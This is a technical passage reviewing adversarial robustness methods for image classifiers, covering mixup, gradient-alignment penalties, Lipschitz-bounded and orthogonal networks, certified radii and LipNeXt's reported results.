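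A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with an approximation of this kind had nearly the same training and test performance as one trained with mixup. Carratino and colleagues had to leave out one curvature term because it made training unstable. With cross-entropy, the pull towards the target weakens as predictions become confident, but blended labels keep this pull active by discouraging extreme confidence.

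One input is enough to see how mixup arrives at a target other than zero. Let x have mean zero and variance s², let the correct output be bx, and fit wx with the squared loss ½(wx − bx)². The derivatives of the three parts of the mixup loss with respect to w, divided by s², are:

- ordinary loss: w − b;
- first-order term: −(2w − b)/3;
- second-order term: w/3.

They add up to (2/3)(w − b), so the best slope is exactly b. At that slope, the first-order term pushes w up by b/3 and the second-order term pushes it down by the same amount. If the penalty kept only the second-order term, the best slope would be below b.

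The same cancellation happens for any linear regression with an intercept (a constant added to the output), because the prediction error on a blend is the same blend of the errors on the two original examples. Carratino and colleagues conclude that mixup has no effect on the fitted model in this case, so it cannot make the model more robust. With or without mixup, a linear regression trained on the labels of the two classes in the earlier example has weights proportional to (0.25, 25), and an l2 change of 0.02 to a class mean is enough to make it misclassify.

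DLoss, a penalty for regression, makes the matching explicit. It compares the model's slope between two data points with the slope of the data,

(y′ − y)/‖x′ − x‖₂,

and penalises the difference. In the one-input example the target is again b. DLoss is a method for predicting numbers, and success there means lower prediction error, not resistance to attack.

For distant images, matching the slope and shrinking it would lead to similar classifiers, because the straight line between two random CIFAR-10 images is already almost flat on the scale of an attack. The choice matters more for close pairs. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 2.75 apart. If the probability of the correct class fell steadily from 1 to 0 between them, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could lower it by 0.18. However, the earlier derivation showed that shrinking the average squared slope over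 the whole segment, with the endpoints fixed, leads to the same straight line as matching.

### Aligning the gradient with another class

*Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) uses a direction between classes for nearly the opposite purpose. Let ℓ(x) be the score of the nearest wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and let Δx be the vector from x to the closest possible input of that wrong class. The paper measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between ∇ℓ and Δx. It subtracts this cosine from the training loss, so minimising the loss encourages the gradient to point towards the other class.

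The argument for doing so is geometric. Suppose the network is linear around two inputs x₁ and x₂ of different classes, with the decision boundary between them. The distances from the two inputs to the boundary, measured at right angles to it, add up to the length of x₂ − x₁ along the boundary's normal:

distance₁ + distance₂ = ‖x₂ − x₁‖₂ · cos.

If the gradient is parallel to the line joining the two inputs, their distances to the decision boundary add up to the full distance between them. If the gradient is nearly perpendicular to that line, the boundary crosses the line at a shallow angle and passes close to both inputs.

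Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one class at radius 1.0 and the other at 1.3. The most robust classifier puts its boundary at radius 1.15, halfway between the spheres, so every point has a margin of 0.15. The classifier's gradient points straight from one sphere to the other, so the cosine between the gradient and that direction is 1.

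A penalty on the slope along Δx acts on ∇ℓ · Δx, which equals ‖∇ℓ‖₂‖Δx‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training can reduce the penalty by shortening the gradient, which helps against attacks, or by turning the gradient away from the other class, which moves the boundary closer. Turning may be easier because the classification loss requires the score to change between the classes. The two linear classifiers show this conflict. Both change their score by 1 between the class means, and the data-direction penalty uses partners from the same class.

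| Weights | Data-direction penalty | Full penalty | Cosine with the line between class means | l2 change needed at a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 25) | 0.125 | 625 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.005) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The data-direction penalty favours the first classifier, while the alignment penalty and the full gradient penalty favour the second. These two penalties favour the same classifier because the full penalty removes any slope that does not help to separate the classes. A similar cosine appears in Zhang and colleagues' theorem on Mixup's robustness, whose proof relies on alignment because the radius grows as the gradient lines up with the direction from the image to the mean.

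The alignment experiments are consistent with the geometric argument. Networks adversarially trained with PGD had better-aligned gradients than ordinary networks, and adding the alignment penalty to ordinary training made networks more robust. If adversarial training turns gradients towards other classes, then a larger share of a robust network's slope lies along directions between classes, and a data-direction penalty would reduce that share. These results support using data directions to steer the gradient, but not flattening the loss along them.

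Alignment and robustness are less closely linked in practice than in the theorem. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that the most robust network was not always the best aligned, and they offer the penalty as evidence that alignment helps, not as a replacement for other defences. A cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, and it measures direction only at x. A network could be perfectly aligned at every training image while its output still curves sharply between the image and the decision boundary.

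The direction is also hard to find. A random image of another class will not work as a partner, because one gradient cannot point at many distant images at once. The method needs the closest possible input of another class, which may not be in the training set, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimate it with GANs. For datasets with two classes, they train a generator to produce the smallest change that makes an image pass for the other class. For CIFAR-10, they use an existing class-conditional GAN and search for the generated image closest to each original in each of the nine other classes. Doing this in advance for 50,000 training images takes 450,000 searches, so the better direction again requires much more computation than picking a partner from the batch.

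## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and the guarantees they give

A bound on the global Lipschitz constant K limits a network's slope at every input and in every direction, whereas gradient penalties, mixup and alignment penalties control its behaviour only at chosen inputs. The bound can therefore guarantee that no attack below a certain size will change a prediction. This guarantee needs an upper bound on K that is both valid and small, and most methods get one by controlling each layer's Lipschitz constant separately.

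### The layerwise bound

Suppose that one layer, h₁, stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁, and the next, h₂, by at most K₂. Then

‖h₂(h₁(x)) − h₂(h₁(x′))‖₂ ≤ K₂‖h₁(x) − h₁(x′)‖₂ ≤ K₂K₁‖x − x′‖₂.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, because each layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its own constant. In a linear layer Wx + b, the bias b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer's constant is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. This is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. The l2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

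The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute, but as a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant it is usually far too large. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, give a bound of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The network can stretch a change in its input that much only if the change leaves each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1.5 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.5, the bound is 2.25, but together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.75.

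Activations make the bound looser still. *CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the absolute value, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound, which is the product of these norms, is 2.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*). LipSDP finds tighter upper bounds by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. In ul Abdeen and colleagues' training method, the computation for the semidefinite programming step grows with the cube of the number of activation units. They show that the problem can be split into one small problem per layer, but the solution for each layer is the square of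 its spectral norm, which leads back to the product bound.

For large networks, the product bound can be far too loose to describe how the network behaves. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting every weight matrix. To match an unconstrained model's 39.4% accuracy on internet text, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Yet the constrained model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model. Keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy to 21.2%.

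### From a margin to a certified radius

As shown earlier, no attack of l2 size below m/(√2 · K), the certified radius, can change a prediction with margin m, the gap between the two highest scores. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. The √2 in the radius is the length of that second vector.

With a margin of 0.5 and K = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.354, and no attack of smaller l2 length can succeed. If the best available bound on K were 58, the certified radius at the same margin would be only 0.006.

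A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on K. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary 56-layer residual network and for a network with K = 1. The residual network's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07) ≈ 103. The network with K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

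The certificate takes one forward pass, because the margin comes with the prediction. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large images, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel and found its Lipschitz certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing.

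A certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

### Penalties that encourage a small constant

Soft regularisation adds a term to the loss that favours a small Lipschitz constant but does not enforce one. The simplest version penalises the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W, which is its largest singular value σ. If u and v are the matching output and input directions, the derivative of ½σ² with respect to W is σuvᵀ. The update W − λσuvᵀ multiplies σ by 1 − λ and leaves the other singular values unchanged.

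Parseval networks, which Cissé and others introduced in 2017, push all the singular values towards 1 with the penalty

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

With β and the learning rate both equal to ½, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to (3σ − σ³)/2. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. During training, however, the classification loss moves the singular values away from 1 again, and Brau and colleagues note that there is time for only a few such steps after each update. The remaining errors multiply across layers, so if all 50 layers of a network had a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound would be 11.5, and the certified radii would be 11.5 times smaller than with exact norms of 1.

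Bungert and colleagues avoid the layerwise bound with CLIP, short for "cheap Lipschitz training". (It is unrelated to the image–text model of the same name.) CLIP estimates the constant of the whole network from pairs of inputs:

1. Set aside some images and pair each with a noisy copy.
2. Before each weight update, move both inputs of every pair by gradient ascent to increase the ratio ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂/‖x − x′‖₂.
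3. Add λ times the largest ratio among the pairs to the loss.
4. Raise λ when training accuracy is above a chosen target, and lower it otherwise.

On Fashion-MNIST, a standard network had 1.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with an l2 budget of 2. Weight decay raised this to 6.0% and CLIP to 13.0%, both with a target of 90% training accuracy. Clean accuracy was 92.0% for the standard network, 89.6% with weight decay and 88.9% with CLIP. On MNIST, CLIP with the same target raised PGD accuracy from 25.3% to 36.2% and clean accuracy from 89.8% to 91.6%. These are small gains on small networks, and for each network Bungert and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best against PGD.

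CLIP gives no certificate, because a certificate needs an upper bound on K and the largest ratio among a finite set of pairs is a lower bound. The problem is worse for the data-direction penalty, because it uses whatever direction the training points give instead of searching for the steepest pairs, as CLIP does.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A designer can instead choose layers whose Lipschitz constant stays at most 1 throughout training. The product bound then guarantees K ≤ 1 for the whole network. One way is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This also scales down the other singular values, so 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

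Such shrinkage adds up in a deep network. If each of 50 layers passed on only 90% of a change in its input, the scores would receive about 0.5% of the original change. The network would satisfy K ≤ 1 easily, but its margins would be tiny and so would its certified radii. Orthogonal matrices avoid this. If WᵀW = I, then

‖Wx‖₂² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖₂²,

so the layer preserves every length. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also prove the rectangular case: a matrix with more inputs than outputs must lose some directions, but it can preserve length in the rest and still have a constant of exactly 1.

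An ordinary gradient descent step would leave an orthogonal weight matrix no longer orthogonal, so many methods train a free matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. For example, a method can set A = θ − θᵀ and W = exp(A). Since Aᵀ = −A, we have WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I, so W is orthogonal. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, and several methods do it in the frequency domain, which adds Fourier transforms to each layer. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library that collects many of these layers.

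The activations should preserve length as well. ReLU loses any change in a unit whose input is negative. MinMax groups the units in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one, so both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) become (3, −1). Sorting only reorders the values, so the vector keeps its length. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way. Brau and colleagues report proofs that GroupSort networks, and residual ReLU networks with K ≤ 1, can approximate any function with that constant. These proofs cover only functions with a single output, and it is an open question whether the same holds for a vector of class scores.

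With K fixed, training has to produce large margins. A suitable loss is

max(0, √2 · Kε − m),

with m now the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. This loss is zero only when the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. An unconstrained network could reduce it by multiplying all its scores by 1,000, which would improve nothing. A network with K ≤ 1 cannot do this, and has to move the decision boundary away from the image.

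### LipNeXt

Until recently, certified networks of this kind were small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is an attempt to remove this limit. It represents an image as a grid of positions with many values, called channels, at each position. Most versions have 32 blocks, and each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
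2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, with values that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Then multiply by Rᵀ.
4. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values and leave the others unchanged.

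None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. After the last block, the network takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, which cannot increase that distance either.

The shifts take the place of convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify them with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time. At least for kernels less than half as wide as the image, such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, in which case it shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features had been.

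The optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ, instead of adding an update to it. When Δ is small, the optimiser approximates the exponential with the first few terms of its power series. The shortest approximation, A = I + Δ + ½Δ², is not exactly orthogonal, because AᵀA = I + ¼Δ⁴. At the sizes of Δ for which Hu and colleagues use it, one update stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. After each epoch, they remove the accumulated error by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

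This overhead is at most five matrix multiplications per update for each weight matrix, and it does not grow with batch size. In a layer with 2,048 channels that processes 65,536 positions per batch, it would add about 5% to the computation for the three matrix products in a standard training step. The data-direction penalty doubles the computation for those products but works with any architecture.

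The table gives LipNeXt's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at three l2 radii, both as percentages. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
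| CIFAR-10 | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | Yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | No | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

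On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger network has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower certified accuracy to overfitting on a small dataset. Training with generated images reverses this difference.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for l2 radii of 36/255 and 1. The table compares them with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet, and gives the training time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. None of these networks used generated images.

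| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 17.8 |

Hu and colleagues do not state the number of epochs, but at the reported speed, 100 epochs of the largest network would take about 30 hours on that machine. LipNeXt is fast for its size partly because it trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed and BRONet's Fourier transforms need higher precision.

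At the smaller radius, BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7%, only half a point below a LipNeXt with 23 times as many parameters. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's gain over LiResNet is about eight points. In scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going deeper than 64 blocks brought no further gain.

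### Where a decade of progress came from

Researchers had bounded networks' Lipschitz constants layer by layer since the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks, but the bounds were too large to certify much. Parseval networks and spectral normalisation then limited the layers' norms, and from 2019 onwards researchers developed length-preserving activations and several exactly orthogonal layers. Brau and colleagues describe this work as narrowing the gap between empirical robustness and formal guarantees.

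New layer designs account for only part of the improvement. A 2021 network with layers based on the Cayley transform, another way to construct orthogonal matrices, had 21 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. A later network with the same kind of layer reached 77.7% with 68 million parameters and generated training images. The best LipNeXt reaches 81.7%. More data, larger networks and better training could therefore provide about 16 of the 20 points gained since 2021 without a new kind of layer. More data has diminishing returns, however, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

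Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant. Such a layer outputs weighted averages of its inputs, with weights that depend on dot products between those inputs, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Modified versions of attention do have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This kind of certificate therefore cannot simply be applied to the vision transformers that do well after adversarial training.

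The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Tobler and others checked the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Even without such flaws, the usual way of computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates K and overstates every radius. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose guarantee depends on low-precision arithmetic throughout training.

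### Certified l2 accuracy and robust l-infinity accuracy

It is tempting to set LipNeXt's 81.7% beside the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey achieved on CIFAR-10. The comparison would be meaningless, because the budgets differ so much. A radius of 36/255 in the l2 norm means a total length of 0.141. An attacker who spreads this length evenly over all 3,072 pixel values can change each by only

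36/(255 × √3,072) ≈ 0.65/255.

The certificate therefore covers l-infinity attacks up to 0.65/255, about a twelfth of the standard 8/255. The largest l2 radius in the CIFAR-10 results is 108/255, where certified accuracy is 55.8% and the certificate covers l-infinity attacks up to 1.95/255. Covering all l-infinity attacks up to 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 1.74.

Although the l2 budget allows a smaller total length, an attacker can use all 0.141 of it to change one pixel value by 36/255, which the l-infinity budget does not allow. A network could therefore do well under one threat model and badly under the other.

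*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that, for randomised smoothing, converting l2 guarantees into l-infinity ones through such norm inequalities can match the best certified results. On high-resolution images, however, the converted radius becomes very small. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity attacks only up to 0.66/255.

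Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since a network may resist attacks that its certificate does not cover, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. The closest available comparison is with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey, which average 76.36% under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424. Part of this 20-point gap may be a real difference in robustness, and part may arise because the certificate underestimates LipNeXt's robustness. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt would help separate the two, but Hu and colleagues report only certified accuracy.

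### Why slopes at sampled points certify nothing

Slopes measured at training points give only a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant, so the constant can be very large even when those slopes are small.

A small construction shows how badly this can fail. Take a classifier that has zero penalty at every training image, and choose a point c at an l2 distance of 0.02 from one of those images, x. Add the following spike to the score of a wrong class:

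a · max(0, 1 − ‖z − c‖₂/0.01),

where z is the input and a is larger than the margin at c. The spike is zero beyond a distance of 0.01 from c. If no training image lies within that distance, all the scores and gradients at the training images stay the same, and so does every penalty measured there. Yet the classifier now gets c wrong, and c is only 0.02 from x.

Even a data-direction penalty evaluated at every point on every segment between training images would miss some narrow spikes in the network's output. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images have about 1.25 billion connecting segments, but line segments fill no volume in 3,072 dimensions. There is always a point near x that lies on none of them, and a narrow enough spike around that point touches none of them. A network trained by gradient descent may have no such spikes, but attacks have to test for them or a separate proof has to rule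 them out.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that certified defences replace the set of outputs an attacker can reach with a larger set that is easier to compute, called an outer approximation. If every margin in the larger set is positive, the attacker cannot change the prediction. Sampled slopes describe a smaller set than the attacker can reach, so they cannot establish this. A product bound can still be computed for a network trained with a data-direction penalty, but the penalty does nothing to keep the layers' spectral norms small, so the resulting radii would probably be too small to be useful.

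### The cost in accuracy

A global bound does not by itself have to make a network less accurate, although loss of accuracy is a common objection to such bounds. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives K = 1 without changing any prediction. The CIFAR-10 training images do not require a steep classifier either, as the distances between them showed.

Training for large margins lowers accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1. Both use the same architecture, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings, chiefly the larger target radius. However, Newhouse and colleagues found that a tighter bound did not reduce accuracy in a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10. They compared two networks with clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of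 7,618.8 and the other 15.2. These bounds measure inputs and outputs by their root-mean-square size, and for 3,072 inputs and ten scores they correspond to l2 constants of about 435 and 0.87. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as l2 attacks grew larger.

The objection is now much weaker on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is slightly above the 91.79% average for the networks that Bunzel surveyed at an l2 budget of 0.5. However, those networks were trained for a somewhat larger budget, and many had fewer parameters. The objection still holds on ImageNet. Even at the small radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is 16 points below the average for adversarially trained networks and 27 points below that of the undefended Swin-B transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used for comparison.
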